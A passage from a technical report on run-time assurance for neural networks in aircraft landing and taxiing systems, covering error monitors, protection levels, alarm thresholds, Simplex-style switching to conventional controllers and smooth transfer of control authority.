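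This monitor can catch failures caused by fresh snow on the runway. It may also trip when a new hangar appears beside the runway, although the hangar does not affect the position estimate. A missed failure is more dangerous than a false alarm. If the network picks out a parallel runway instead of the assigned one, the monitor may not trip because nothing in the image is unusual, yet the position estimate is wrong by hundreds of metres. The distance between v and m also depends on which features the network has learned. If its inner layer hardly responds to the difference between snow and concrete, v will be close to m and the monitor will not trip.

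### Why a confident network can be wrong

A network can also estimate its own uncertainty. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma et al., 2026), a study led by Airbus researchers, adds such an estimate to a network already trained to find the corners of a runway. The researchers freeze the original network and train extra layers to predict how far each estimated corner is likely to be from its true position. They then calibrate these predictions on images held back from training, so that a region labelled 95% contains the true corner about 95% of the time. Freezing the original network leaves the corner positions it predicts unchanged, which matters because changing them could require renewed certification.

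The extra layers learn from the errors the network made on its training images. Klushyn and colleagues state that the uncertainty estimates are therefore specific to images like those. If the training data contained no snow, the layers did not learn from the errors that snow causes, so they may predict a small uncertainty for a position that is badly wrong. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that a network may be "highly confident yet severely incorrect" on unfamiliar images.

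Large errors can be more common than the estimate suggests, even on familiar images. Engineers often assume that errors follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. In tests on a general collection of photographs, Klushyn and colleagues found that a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted the errors better. Errors larger than 4.6 standard deviations occur about once in 200,000 predictions under a Gaussian distribution, but about once in 500 under a Student-t distribution with the same standard deviation and five degrees of freedom.

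### Checking the corners against the runway's shape

GPS receivers face a similar problem, because a faulty satellite can send a signal that looks normal. They use receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which checks whether redundant measurements agree with each other. Valentin and colleagues adapted it to a network that finds the four corners of a runway:

1. The network predicts where each corner is in the image and how uncertain that prediction is.
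2. Conventional software finds the camera position and attitude that best fit all the corners.
3. It calculates where the real corners would appear from that position, and measures the gap between each one and the network's prediction.
4. It divides the gaps by the predicted uncertainties, squares the results and adds them up. If the total exceeds a limit, it rejects the position.

The four corners provide eight coordinates. Solving for the camera's position and attitude uses six, which leaves two for checking. If the errors are random and Gaussian, the probability that the sum of the squared normalized residuals exceeds t is e^(−t/2), so a limit of 23 gives one false alarm in 100,000 images.

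Valentin and colleagues trained their networks on 10,093 runway images and tested them on 1,261 others. The best versions were wrong by less than a pixel on average and processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. To simulate a fault, the researchers misplaced the far end of the runway by 184 metres. No camera position could fit the resulting corners, and the totals were clearly separate from the normal ones. A smaller error would be harder to detect, and the researchers say the method still needs testing on real-world images.

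The check misses errors that are correlated across the corners. If every corner moves the same way, the corners still fit together and the gaps are zero. For example, the check will pass if the network has found a parallel runway of the same size.

#### Protection levels

A position that passes the check may still be inaccurate. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate how inaccurate it could be. A protection level is a bound that the true error will exceed only with a small, specified probability, even if the check has missed a fault. Software compares it with the alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the operation. If the protection level is larger, the aircraft stops relying on the camera, although no fault has appeared. The formula is:

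protection level = g·λ + k·σ

The first term covers a missed fault. Here λ is the size of the mismatch that the check would detect with the required probability, and g is how far the worst kind of fault moves the position per unit of mismatch. The second term covers ordinary errors, where σ is the standard deviation of the position and k is how many standard deviations the bound must cover, about 4.6 in the paper's example. The example allows a total risk of one in 100,000 and assigns half of it to faults. If each corner is faulty in one image in 10,000, the check can miss about one fault in 80 and stay within that half.

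Bruvik and colleagues applied this to a simulated runway 50 metres wide. At 2 kilometres, the protection level was over 700 metres along the runway, and between 24 and 52 metres sideways and in height. When another source, such as the inertial sensors, supplied the aircraft's attitude, the protection level fell to under 140 metres along the runway, about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres in height.

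The larger figures would rule out every tier for the landing network, since even the advisory-only tier allows a disagreement of at most 10 metres. If the attitude is known, the camera would meet the 3-metre sideways limit for full authority, but not a 5-metre limit in height.

Using more points on the runway also helps. At 1 kilometre, with the attitude unknown, the protection level along the runway fell from over 400 metres with four points to about 32 metres with 20. Extra points let the software account for two faults at once, which is impossible with only four.

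These figures depend on assumptions that nobody has tested for neural networks. Satellite operators have historical records of faults, but Bruvik and colleagues had to choose a fault rate for the corners. They also had to assume that the faults were independent, although snow or glare could easily affect several corners at once.

### Why two networks can fail together

Comparing a network's output with that of a second network can miss errors that both make. If the two were trained on similar images, the same conditions will be missing from both training sets, even if the networks share no weights. They may also use the same camera, in which case dirt or glare would affect both.

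Suppose each of two landing networks makes a dangerous error on one approach in 10,000. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on one approach in 100 million. But if a tenth of each network's errors come from conditions that mislead both, they will be wrong together on at least one approach in 100,000, which is 1,000 times as often. If they are wrong by similar amounts, comparing their outputs will not raise an alarm.

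NASA's two centreline networks had different weaknesses. The first was good overall, with a small bias on one side of the centreline. The second was better on that side but much worse far out on the other. He and Schumann use this difference to switch between the networks, with a conventional fallback for when neither is adequate. However, their rules depend on the aircraft's distance from the centreline, which the networks estimate, so a badly wrong estimate could make the monitor choose the wrong network.

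### Comparison with independent sensors

A sensor that works differently from the network's own can catch the network's errors whatever their cause. Collins Aerospace built a system with such a sensor for taxiing aircraft under Assured Autonomy, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. The company says its partners were Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, and that the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform.

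Earlier simulations had shown why a taxiing network needs monitors. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested an experimental Boeing network in a flight simulator. Their software searched for conditions that made the aircraft stray far from the centreline, and found some in which it left the runway. Retraining the network eliminated several of the failures.

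The Collins system has four monitors, which Cofer describes:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity to estimate its distance from the centreline. This is the preferred source.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations from the last good position. The system uses it only when the first two are unavailable.
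- The confidence monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. The system uses it to decide whether the aircraft can recover after a temporary intervention.

The inertial monitor comes last because its position error grows with the square of time. An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of 0.3 metres after eight seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

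The system responds with one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The choice depends on the aircraft's current position and on where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down allows time for the network's estimate to improve and for the monitors' confidence to increase. It also shortens the stopping distance. With braking of 1 metre per second squared, an aircraft needs 50 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 12.5 metres from 5 metres per second. The graded response therefore avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

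To test the monitors, the team deliberately trained networks badly. They trained one on morning images and ran it at 4 pm, and trained another on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer's slides do not give the number of runs or any rates of false alarms and missed detections, so the system's reliability is unclear. Cofer also asks whether designers can make monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. This is difficult for the computer-vision monitor because it has to find the same line as the network.

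An airliner on approach cannot slow to a crawl or stop if its landing network degrades, but it can drop to a lower tier or go around. The main independent check on the network is the radio beam, which does not depend on the camera or on any training data. But comparing two sources cannot show which one is wrong. If a vehicle near the antenna bends the beam, the monitor will withdraw a network that was right and leave the autopilot following the bent beam. A third source, such as GPS, could show which one is wrong, provided it does not share an error with either of them. For example, a wrong runway position in the aircraft's database would affect both GPS guidance and a network that relies on known runway corners.

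### Checks on the aircraft's motion

The last monitor in the chain checks what the aircraft is doing. It can detect failures with unknown causes, but only after the aircraft has responded to the bad output. In the F-15 simulations, for example, the load on the aircraft kept rising after the monitor had tripped.

The monitoring software in NASA's centreline experiments, R2U2, checks how signals from the network and the aircraft change over time. Engineers write its rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this must not last longer than ten seconds". He and colleagues give several examples:

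- The network's heading error may go outside ±10 degrees, but only for less than two seconds.
- This may happen no more than three times in 20 seconds.
- If a heading error above 10 degrees persists for more than ten seconds, the monitor raises an alarm.

R2U2 can also detect an aircraft weaving along the runway by measuring how much of its motion is at each frequency. A rule added by He and Schumann flags network output that stays exactly constant for too long, which could catch a frozen camera image.

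These delays suit a slow aircraft. Another rule limits the taxiing speed to 5 metres per second. At that speed, a 10-degree heading error moves the aircraft 8.7 metres sideways in ten seconds. At the airliner's approach speed of 70 metres per second, the same error would move it 122 metres.

The NASA papers describe when the networks fail and how the monitor should respond, but they do not measure how often the monitor detects a failure. Motion checks cannot detect a smooth approach to the wrong line.

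### Setting the limit

Every monitor needs a limit at which it trips. A lower limit catches more real errors but causes more false alarms.

Suppose that when the landing network is working normally, the difference between its position and the monitor's follows a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.91 metres. The table compares four limits under this assumption. The last column gives the probability that a check misses a steady error of 5 metres.

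| Limit | False alarms | 5-metre errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 check in 36 | 0.05% |
| 3 m | 1 check in 1,000 | 1.4% |
| 4 m | 1 check in 90,000 | 14% |
| 5 m | 1 check in 26 million | 50% |

A better sensor reduces both false alarms and missed errors. If the standard deviation were halved, a 3-metre limit would cause a false alarm on about one check in 20 billion and would miss a 5-metre error about once in 200,000 checks.

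The limit also affects the delay. If the network's position drifts sideways at 1 metre per second, it takes three seconds to reach the 3-metre limit. At 0.1 metres per second it takes 30 seconds, but the error when the monitor trips is still about 3 metres. The limit therefore determines how large the error becomes during a slow drift, while the response time of the monitor and the switch matters for a sudden jump. In either case, the monitor must trip while the conventional system can still safely take over.

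### Requiring alarms to persist

A monitor that checks the network ten times a second makes 410 checks in the 41 seconds from a height of 150 metres to touchdown. If the false-alarm rate is one check in 1,000 and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999⁴¹⁰, or about 34%, so the network would lose authority needlessly on about one approach in three.

A common remedy is a persistence rule, under which the monitor trips only after several alarms in a row. For this reason, He and Schumann tolerate short, infrequent violations. If the landing monitor requires five alarms in a row and the checks are independent, the probability of a false trip falls to about 4 × 10⁻¹³ per approach.

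Real checks are not independent. A patch of glare that disturbs one image will probably disturb the next, a tenth of a second later. If the false-alarm rate is still one in 1,000 on average, but each alarm has a 0.9 chance of persisting to the next check, the probability of a false trip is about 2.7% per approach. That is tens of billions of times higher than it would be if the checks were independent.

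The rule also removes far fewer false trips than it seems to. Persistent alarms come in clusters, so fewer approaches have any. A monitor that tripped on the first alarm would trip falsely on about 4% of approaches, and waiting for five alarms removes only about a third of those trips. Reducing false trips to one approach in 1,000 would take 36 alarms in a row, which adds 3.5 seconds. That is nearly all of the four seconds allowed in the earlier examples for detecting and removing an error.

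Requiring five alarms in a row adds a delay of 0.4 seconds if the fault triggers every check, and longer if the fault is near the limit. If each check has an 80% chance of detecting the fault, independently of the others, getting five in a row takes an average of about ten checks, or one second. At 50%, it takes an average of 62 checks, or about six seconds.

A designer can reduce the problem by measuring how long false alarms last on recorded approaches, instead of assuming they are independent. The monitor can also respond immediately to extreme evidence, such as a 40-metre jump in position, and apply the persistence rule only to small disagreements.

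A rule can also limit how often the system switches networks. In the conference version of their paper, He and Schumann give a rule for changing to a second network after 11 am. The image must have been blurred for at least ten seconds. The second network must also have been inactive for the previous 20 seconds, which keeps the system from switching back and forth between the networks.

### From alarms to a tier

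The simplest way to combine several monitors is to let any one of them reduce the network's authority. This catches the most failures, but the false alarms add up. If five monitors each trip needlessly on 1% of approaches, at least one will trip needlessly on about 5%. Requiring two monitors to agree would cut this to about 0.1% if they are independent. But a failure that only one monitor can detect, such as a steady error on a familiar-looking image, would go unreported.

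He et al. combine their monitors with simple logical conditions and suggest calculating probabilities as a more elaborate alternative. For example, suppose the landing network is dangerously wrong on one approach in 10,000. An unfamiliar-image alarm occurs on 90% of those approaches and on 2% of the others. A persistent disagreement with the radio beam occurs on 98% of the dangerous approaches and 0.1% of the others.

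By Bayes' rule, the unfamiliar-image alarm alone raises the probability that the network is dangerously wrong from 0.01% to about 0.4%. The disagreement alone raises it to about 9%, and the two together raise it to about 82%, assuming that neither alarm makes the other more likely on a given kind of approach. Two alarms together should therefore reduce the network's authority more than either would alone.

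For the landing network above 60 metres, the designer could turn this into fixed rules, which are easier to verify than a probability calculated in flight. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Evidence | Highest tier allowed |
|---|---|
| All monitors normal, and positions within 3 m | Full authority |
| Unfamiliar image, but positions within 3 m | Limited authority |
| Positions 3 to 6 m apart for five checks, with a familiar image | Limited authority |
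| Positions 6 to 10 m apart for five checks, with a familiar image | Advisory-only |
| Unfamiliar image, and positions more than 3 m apart for five checks | Conventional system |
| Positions more than 10 m apart for five checks | Conventional system |
| Corners do not fit the runway's shape for five checks | Conventional system |
| Outside the ODD, or a 40 m jump in position | Conventional system, immediately |

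If several rows apply, the aircraft uses the lowest tier. An unfamiliar image does not completely end the network's authority while the positions agree, because the beam provides direct evidence that the network is still accurate. That evidence weakens below 60 metres, where the monitor no longer has the beam, so an unfamiliar-image alarm there should end the network's authority completely.

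## Moving between tiers without an abrupt change in control

When a monitor trips, the aircraft has to reduce the network's authority early enough for the conventional system to recover from whatever the network has done, and gently enough not to jolt the aircraft or startle the pilot. These requirements conflict because a gentle change takes time, and until it is complete the aircraft still partly follows a command that may be wrong.

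The US regulation on autopilots and related equipment, eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, forbids hazardous deviations from the flight path even after a malfunction, assuming the pilot starts to correct them within a reasonable time. It also limits the transient when the system engages, switches or disengages. The wording dates from 2006 and does not mention learned components.

### The recoverable region

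The simplest form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches control from an untrusted controller to a trusted one. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s and 2000s, according to a poster by the engineering company Barron Associates. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish it from safety filters because its backup takes over all at once, not gradually. It is still in favour. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses it for the run-time layer of its proposed assurance scheme.

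The decision module has to know when the trusted controller can still cope. The recoverable region is the trusted controller's own safe set, the states from which it could take over now and keep the vehicle safe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set R for which:

- f(s, β(s)) is in R for every state s in R, where β(s) is the trusted controller's command in that state and f gives the state one time step later
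- R contains no unsafe states

Their main example is a small simulated rover whose trusted controller starts by braking. The rover stops in 0.2 metres when it brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared from its top speed of 0.8 metres per second. It must also stay 0.2 metres from any obstacle, plus 0.01 metres to allow for gaps between its sensors. At top speed, its state is therefore recoverable only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away.

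The landing aircraft's recoverable region depends on height and rate of descent. With the usual one-second delay and 0.3 g pull-up, an aircraft descending at v metres per second can go around if its height h satisfies:

h ≥ v + v²/(2 × 0.3g)

This gives 6 metres on a normal approach and 9.7 metres if the network has wrongly added the full 1.5 metres per second of descent it is allowed to command. The height has to come from a source other than the network.

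Some backup controllers are too complicated for a designer to work out in advance the region from which they can keep the aircraft safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can be used instead. Hobbs and colleagues describe the general idea of calculating the backup's path in flight and reverting to the most recent safe path if necessary. In the simulations by Mehmood and colleagues, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. The designer of a conventional autopilot can usually calculate the region beforehand because the controller is simpler, which leaves less to go wrong in flight.

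### The last safe moment to switch

The aircraft keeps moving after a fault appears and before the conventional system takes effect, so the monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the edge of the recoverable region. Phan and colleagues describe three ways to allow for one time step of movement. The designer can shrink the region by the maximum distance the state could move in one step. If the vehicle's motion is fully predictable, software can instead simulate the next step and check the result. The most general method is reachability analysis, which calculates every state the vehicle could reach in that step and checks whether any lies outside the region.

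*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies reachability analysis to autonomous road vehicles while they are moving. The software switches to a safety controller if the set of positions the vehicle could reach touches an obstacle or overlaps the set that another vehicle could reach.

For the landing aircraft, the calculation has to include all the delays. The table assumes the worst command the network can give, which makes the aircraft descend at 5.2 metres per second. The figures are illustrative.

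| Cause | Time | Height used |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor waits for five alarms in a row | 0.5 s | 2.6 m |
| Computers confirm the fault and switch | 0.1 s | 0.5 m |
| Autopilot and control surfaces respond | 1.0 s | 5.2 m |
| Aircraft pulls up at 0.3 g | 1.8 s | 4.5 m |
| Measured height is too high | – | 0.8 m |
| Total | 3.4 s | 13.6 m |

The last safe moment is therefore at 13.6 metres above the ground. The network's authority ends at 30 metres, so even there the aircraft has about three seconds to spare. At 60 metres it has nine. The designer can use this time to make the transfer gentle.

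#### Choosing a moment before the deadline

Switching as late as possible interferes least with the network, but it leaves no spare time. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), a neural network controlled a simulated local power grid, and the system took control from it only shortly before a safety violation became unavoidable. The paper presents this as an advantage, which is fair for a power grid, but an airliner that waited as long would have to recover at full strength every time.

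Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, calculate the deadline and then look for a better moment before it:

1. The software predicts the vehicle's path under the untrusted controller.
2. It finds when that path would first leave the recoverable region.
3. It gives each earlier moment a cost. The cost rises with the vehicle's distance from its recovery path and with the difference between the two controllers' commands, and falls if switching would bring the vehicle closer to the recovery path than carrying on would.
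4. It switches at the moment with the lowest cost, or as soon as the vehicle reaches the edge of the region.

Switching is safe at any moment before the deadline, so a badly chosen cost function makes the handover rougher but not dangerous. In 20 simulated flights past an obstacle of uncertain size, a small drone using this method never collided. It took 5.2 seconds on average, compared with 6.7 for a filter that blended the same two controllers. In seven flights the drone reached the edge of the region before the planned moment, and switching there worked each time. The results show that late switching can be safe, but they don't include a measure of the jolt, so they don't show that the cost function makes the handover smooth.

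#### NASA's proofs

A NASA team has used a computer proof checker to establish when Simplex switching is safe, whatever the untrusted controller does. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, assume that the monitor checks a condition M at least every τ seconds, because a real monitor cannot check continuously. They prove that a safety property S always holds if a designer can show three things:

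- At the start, S is true, and so is either M or a handover condition G.
- While the untrusted controller runs, S remains true, and G is true whenever M is false.
- If the trusted controller starts when G is true, it keeps S true for as long as it runs.

One of their examples has two drones flying towards each other along a city street. The trusted controller makes one of them sidestep. If D is the required separation, V the top speed of each drone and A the sideways acceleration, the drone must start to sidestep while the gap is still larger than:

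D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

With D = 50 metres, V = 15 metres per second and A = 4 metres per second squared, the required gap would be 200 metres if the monitor checked continuously. Checking every half second increases it to 215 metres. The proof also requires the interval between checks to be shorter than the five seconds the sidestep takes here. The guarantee applies to drones that move exactly as the equations describe, and the equations leave out wind.

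### How large a transient the rules allow

The regulation defines a transient as a disturbance that is inconsistent with the crew's inputs or outside conditions, and it classes transients as minor or significant. A minor transient does not significantly reduce safety margins, and the crew can easily deal with it, though passengers may feel some discomfort. A significant transient may significantly reduce safety margins and cause non-fatal injuries, but recovering from it must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

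| Event | Largest transient permitted |
|---|---|
| Engaging or switching the system, a mode or a sensor | Minor |
| Disengaging an automatic control function in normal conditions | Minor |
| Disengaging an automatic control function in rare or abnormal conditions | Significant |

The limit on switching has no exception for failures. If the landing aircraft's autopilot stays engaged and switches from the network's position to the radio beam's, this seems to count as switching a sensor, so the transient would have to be minor even if the network had failed. If the autopilot disengages and leaves the pilot to fly, the looser limit could apply. This is an inference from the wording, and a developer would need to agree it with the regulator.

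The guidance is stricter than the regulation in normal conditions. The FAA advisory circular *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) recommends that disengagement be "free of perceptible transients or out-of-trim forces". The circular describes one acceptable way to comply and is not binding. The FAA lists it as active, with a later Change 2.

Neither the regulation nor the 2014 circular defines a minor transient in g or degrees, so a designer has to propose a numerical limit and have test pilots confirm that it feels minor. The circular does give figures for much worse events, reporting that earlier certification programmes classed a bank of more than 30 degrees when below 1,000 feet, or any load factor below zero, as hazardous.

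The circular also gives timings for a pilot recovering from an autopilot fault. A test should normally allow the pilot at least one second to recognise a sudden fault. The pilot then takes another second to react on an approach, or three seconds in cruise. The pull-up should not exceed about 0.5 g. With these figures, the landing aircraft would need about 9 metres of height to go around under manual control, compared with 17 metres for the four-second delay and 0.3 g in the running example. The longer delay suits a network that drifts better, because the pilot cannot feel a slow drift and has to notice it on the instruments.

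### Carrying out the transfer

Control engineers call their usual method for avoiding a jolt bumpless transfer. The incoming controller starts from the command already in force and moves from there to its own. No aviation rule sets out the steps for a neural network, but for the landing aircraft above 60 metres they could be:

1. Keep the autopilot's beam-following software running throughout the approach. It uses the aircraft's real position and speed, but its commands go nowhere.
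2. When the monitor trips, store the last command that passed the monitor's checks, and stop using the network's output.
3. Calculate the difference, d, between the stored command and the one the beam-following software would give now.
4. Send the aircraft the beam-following command plus d, then reduce d to zero over a time T.
5. Confirm that d is zero, that the beam is still valid and that the aircraft is moving towards it. If any check fails, go around.

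For a time t after the transfer begins, the command is:

u(t) = u_conventional(t) + d·(1 − t/T)

Suppose the network's height differs from the beam's by 5 metres. The autopilot commands 0.2 metres per second of vertical speed for each metre of error, so switching sources changes the command by 1 metre per second. If the software removes this difference evenly over two seconds, the average acceleration is 0.5 metres per second squared, or about 0.05 g. The unwanted vertical speed averages 0.5 metres per second over that time, so it can add up to 1 metre of height error.

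| Length of fade | Average acceleration | Extra height error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.20 g | 0.25 m |
| 1 s | 0.10 g | 0.5 m |
| 2 s | 0.05 g | 1 m |
| 4 s | 0.03 g | 2 m |

For any vertical-speed difference Δv, the acceleration multiplied by the height error equals Δv²/2 however long the fade lasts, so halving the acceleration doubles the height error. Only a smaller initial difference reduces both, which is another reason to cap the network's commands.

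An even fade still begins and ends with sudden changes in acceleration. An S-shaped fade avoids these changes by starting and finishing slowly. Over the same two seconds, it produces the same height error, but the acceleration peaks at about 0.08 g in the middle.

The fade should start from the stored command, not the network's live output. If the network's position jumped by 40 metres halfway through a fade from the live output, half of the resulting command would still reach the aircraft.

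### Stored errors

A standby controller can accumulate an error while it waits. Most autopilots contain an integrator, which adds up the error over time so that the autopilot can correct a steady disturbance such as a headwind. Suppose that for each metre the aircraft is off the beam, the integrator adds 0.02 metres per second to the commanded vertical speed every second. If the network flies the aircraft 2 metres below the beam for 20 seconds, the standby integrator builds up a command to climb 0.8 metres per second faster. A command of 0.4 is enough to correct a 2-metre error, but at the transfer the autopilot would add the two and command 1.2, and the aircraft would climb through the beam.

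Resetting the integrator at the moment of transfer, so that the autopilot's output equals the command in force, removes the jolt but copies the network's error into the autopilot. Suppose the aircraft is 2 metres low and the network is wrongly commanding 0.5 metres per second of extra descent. The reset integrator would hold a command to descend 0.9 metres per second faster, and that command would take a long time to decay. The aircraft would keep sinking away from the beam for about five seconds, until it was 3.1 metres low.

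A better method is to stop the standby integrator from accumulating the network's errors and put the 0.9 metres per second into the fade instead. With a two-second fade, the aircraft stops sinking away from the beam after about one second, when it is 2.2 metres low. The integrator should still keep any correction the aircraft needs, such as for a steady headwind.

### Hidden out-of-trim forces

An aircraft is out of trim if the pilot or an automatic system has to keep a steady force on the controls to hold its attitude. When an automatic system supplies that force, the pilot cannot feel it. Ice on one wing, unbalanced fuel or unequal thrust can gradually increase the force needed until the system reaches the limit of its authority. If the system then disconnects, the aircraft rolls or pitches abruptly, without warning.

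The FAA reports that autopilots have operated normally at the limit of their authority for long periods without the crew realising the danger, and that this can lead to a loss of control after disengagement. Under the heading "bark before bite", it advises alerting the crew while the autopilot is still holding the aircraft. It prefers the autopilot to stay engaged, but if the design includes an automatic disconnection, the alert has to come early enough for the pilot to take hold of the controls and disconnect the autopilot first.

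A network in a control role could hide a force in the same way. To prevent this, conventional software can slowly transfer the steady part of the network's command to the trim system while the network still has authority, so that little force remains when the network disconnects. The transfer needs its own limit, because a steady error in the network's command would otherwise mistrim the aircraft, much as MCAS did when it received false sensor readings.

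The landing network supplies only a position, so the autopilot holds the control forces before and after a change of tier. The danger for this aircraft comes when the pilot takes over at 60 or 30 metres. The FAA calls a system fail-passive if a failure causes no significant deviation in flight path or attitude, and the pilot can easily control any out-of-trim condition it leaves. The same standard would be a good requirement for any tier change that ends with the pilot flying.

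### Faults that leave no time for a fade

Fading out a command that is already causing harm prolongs the harm. If a network in a control role is lowering the nose at 3 degrees per second, fading its command over two seconds lowers the nose by another 3 degrees. On the landing aircraft, this would eventually add 3.7 metres per second to the rate of descent. Removing the command at once jolts the aircraft, but in the direction required.

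A sudden fault in a perception network is easier to deal with. If the network's position estimate jumps by 40 metres in one cycle, the monitor can reject it before it affects the command. The software then stops using the network immediately but can still fade from the last good command. It must always cut off the network's authority immediately, but it doesn't always have to change the aircraft's command at once.

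A go-around needs no fade. Blending the descent and climb commands for two seconds would only lose height, and the autopilot can start the pull-up from whatever vertical speed the aircraft has. The crew expects the 0.3 g acceleration as part of the manoeuvre.

In some states, the conventional system cannot take over directly. For example, an autopilot designed to follow a beam may be unable to recover from a steep bank with the nose down. For such cases, Barron Associates, working on a US Air Force programme, proposed adding transition controllers between the advanced controller and the final backup. On the landing aircraft, one controller could level the wings and stop the descent before another resumed normal guidance. The designer has to establish a separate recoverable region for each extra controller.

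The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious student pilot in 2016, takes control very late. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a recorded voice called "altitude" just above 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000. The instructor also radioed three times, and the system took over at about the time of the third call. The aircraft had been descending at an average of more than 900 feet per second, so waiting another two seconds would have used about 1,800 feet of a final margin of less than 3,000.

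Intervening this late suits a fighter, whose pilot may have good reasons to dive towards the ground and can tolerate a violent recovery. An airliner has less need for it, because a normal approach never requires the crew to fly near the edge of the recoverable region.

### Giving authority back

Run-time assurance overrides the primary controller only while safety requires it. On this principle, an F-16 pilot regains control once Auto GCAS completes the recovery, because the recovery has corrected the flight path that caused the danger. But when a landing network loses authority because of glare or a dirty lens, climbing away from the runway does not remove the glare or clean the lens.

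In the original Simplex designs, according to Phan and colleagues, the untrusted controller stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. Their own system can return control automatically. While the trusted controller is in charge, the network runs in shadow mode, which means that it keeps calculating commands but they do not reach the vehicle. The condition for regaining control is stricter than the condition for keeping it, an arrangement known as hysteresis. Phan and colleagues propose two versions:

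- simulate the vehicle under the network's control for a set time, and return control only if the network would not lose it again
- return control only when the vehicle is a set distance inside the switching boundary

The rover used the second version. At top speed, the network loses control if its next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle, and it regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover covers in five time steps.

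In 10,000 simulated runs, the rover's network lost control in 456. The trusted controller was then in charge for an average of about 16 seconds per run, while the software retrained the network. Phan and colleagues compared the network before and after retraining on the same 1,000 starting positions, without the trusted controller. The network gave an unrecoverable command in 100 runs before retraining and 8 after, and the rover reached its target in 865 runs before and 970 after. They also tested a simulated artificial pancreas with a deliberately undertrained network. It reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards.

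These results have little bearing on a network with fixed weights, which would regain authority with the same weaknesses as before. Its return has to depend on a change in conditions, such as the sun moving out of the camera's view. Phan and colleagues also note that the choice of return condition does not affect safety in their system, because the switch to the trusted controller still works every time. On an aircraft the choice matters more, since each unnecessary switch causes a transient and alters what the crew has to do.

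Slagel and colleagues extend their proofs to systems that give control back, adding the requirement that the trusted controller may stop only when M is true again. A separate rule establishes only that the trusted controller can restore M, not that it always will. Berrueta and colleagues guarantee a single switch to the recovery controller and state that switching back requires a further certified condition.

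#### Conditions for the landing network

The network in the running example cannot regain authority below 150 metres. Above that height, or on a second approach after a go-around, the designer could require all of the following:

- The cause of the demotion has gone, and every monitor is normal.
- The network's position, calculated in shadow mode, has agreed with the beam to within 2 metres on average for 30 seconds. (The limit for losing full authority is 3 metres.)
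- At least 60 seconds have passed since the last change of tier.
- The crew has armed the network again.

The second condition uses an average because about one check in 36 exceeds 2 metres even when the network is healthy. If all 300 checks in 30 seconds had to be within 2 metres, and the checks were independent, a healthy network would pass only about once in 5,000 attempts. The average of the 300 differences varies much less, so it can distinguish a healthy network from one with a steady error. The aircraft descends 110 metres in 30 seconds, so the test has to begin at a height of 260 metres or more.

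Crew consent is useful because a change of tier also changes the pilot's task. If the network regained full authority by itself, the two pilots might have different ideas about whether to take over at 60 metres or 30. Demotion has to be automatic because it may be urgent, but promotion rarely is, so it can wait for the crew's consent.

### Why repeated switching can destabilise an aircraft

Two controllers that are each stable can make an aircraft unstable if control keeps passing between them. For example, suppose an aircraft is 5 metres to one side of the centreline, and a tight controller would steer it back strongly while a gentle one would steer it back weakly. With either controller alone, the aircraft weaves across the centreline, but each swing is 73% as wide as the one before, so after three swings the aircraft is within 2 metres of it.

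Now suppose the aircraft uses the tight controller while it is returning to the centreline and the gentle one while it is moving away. The tight controller makes it cross the line fast, and the gentle one then takes a long time to stop it. If the aircraft would weave twice as fast under the tight controller alone as under the gentle one alone, each swing is 2 × 0.73 = 1.46 times as wide as the last, and after three swings the aircraft is 15.5 metres from the centreline.

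A badly designed monitor could produce this pattern. If the network is the gentle controller, the monitor might withdraw the network's authority whenever the aircraft is far from the centreline and restore it as soon as the aircraft is back on the line. Each decision looks reasonable by itself. The example exaggerates the risk for a typical autopilot, which would be much better damped. However, delays in sensors and control surfaces reduce damping, and the two controllers may differ in more than their strength.

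Hysteresis may not prevent the problem, because a growing oscillation will eventually cross both limits. A minimum time in each tier is more reliable, since it gives each controller time to reduce the swings. In this example, suppose the tight controller takes about 16 seconds to swing from left to right and back, and the gentle one about 32. If each must keep control for at least 30 seconds, every pair of changes leaves the swings less than half as wide. A shorter time might not be enough, so the designer has to calculate the minimum from the slowest oscillation of either controller.

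The last part of an approach is too short for many such periods, so the rule against regaining authority below 150 metres is simpler and safer. With four tiers, the rule allows at most three changes below that height.

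## Telling the crew that authority has changed

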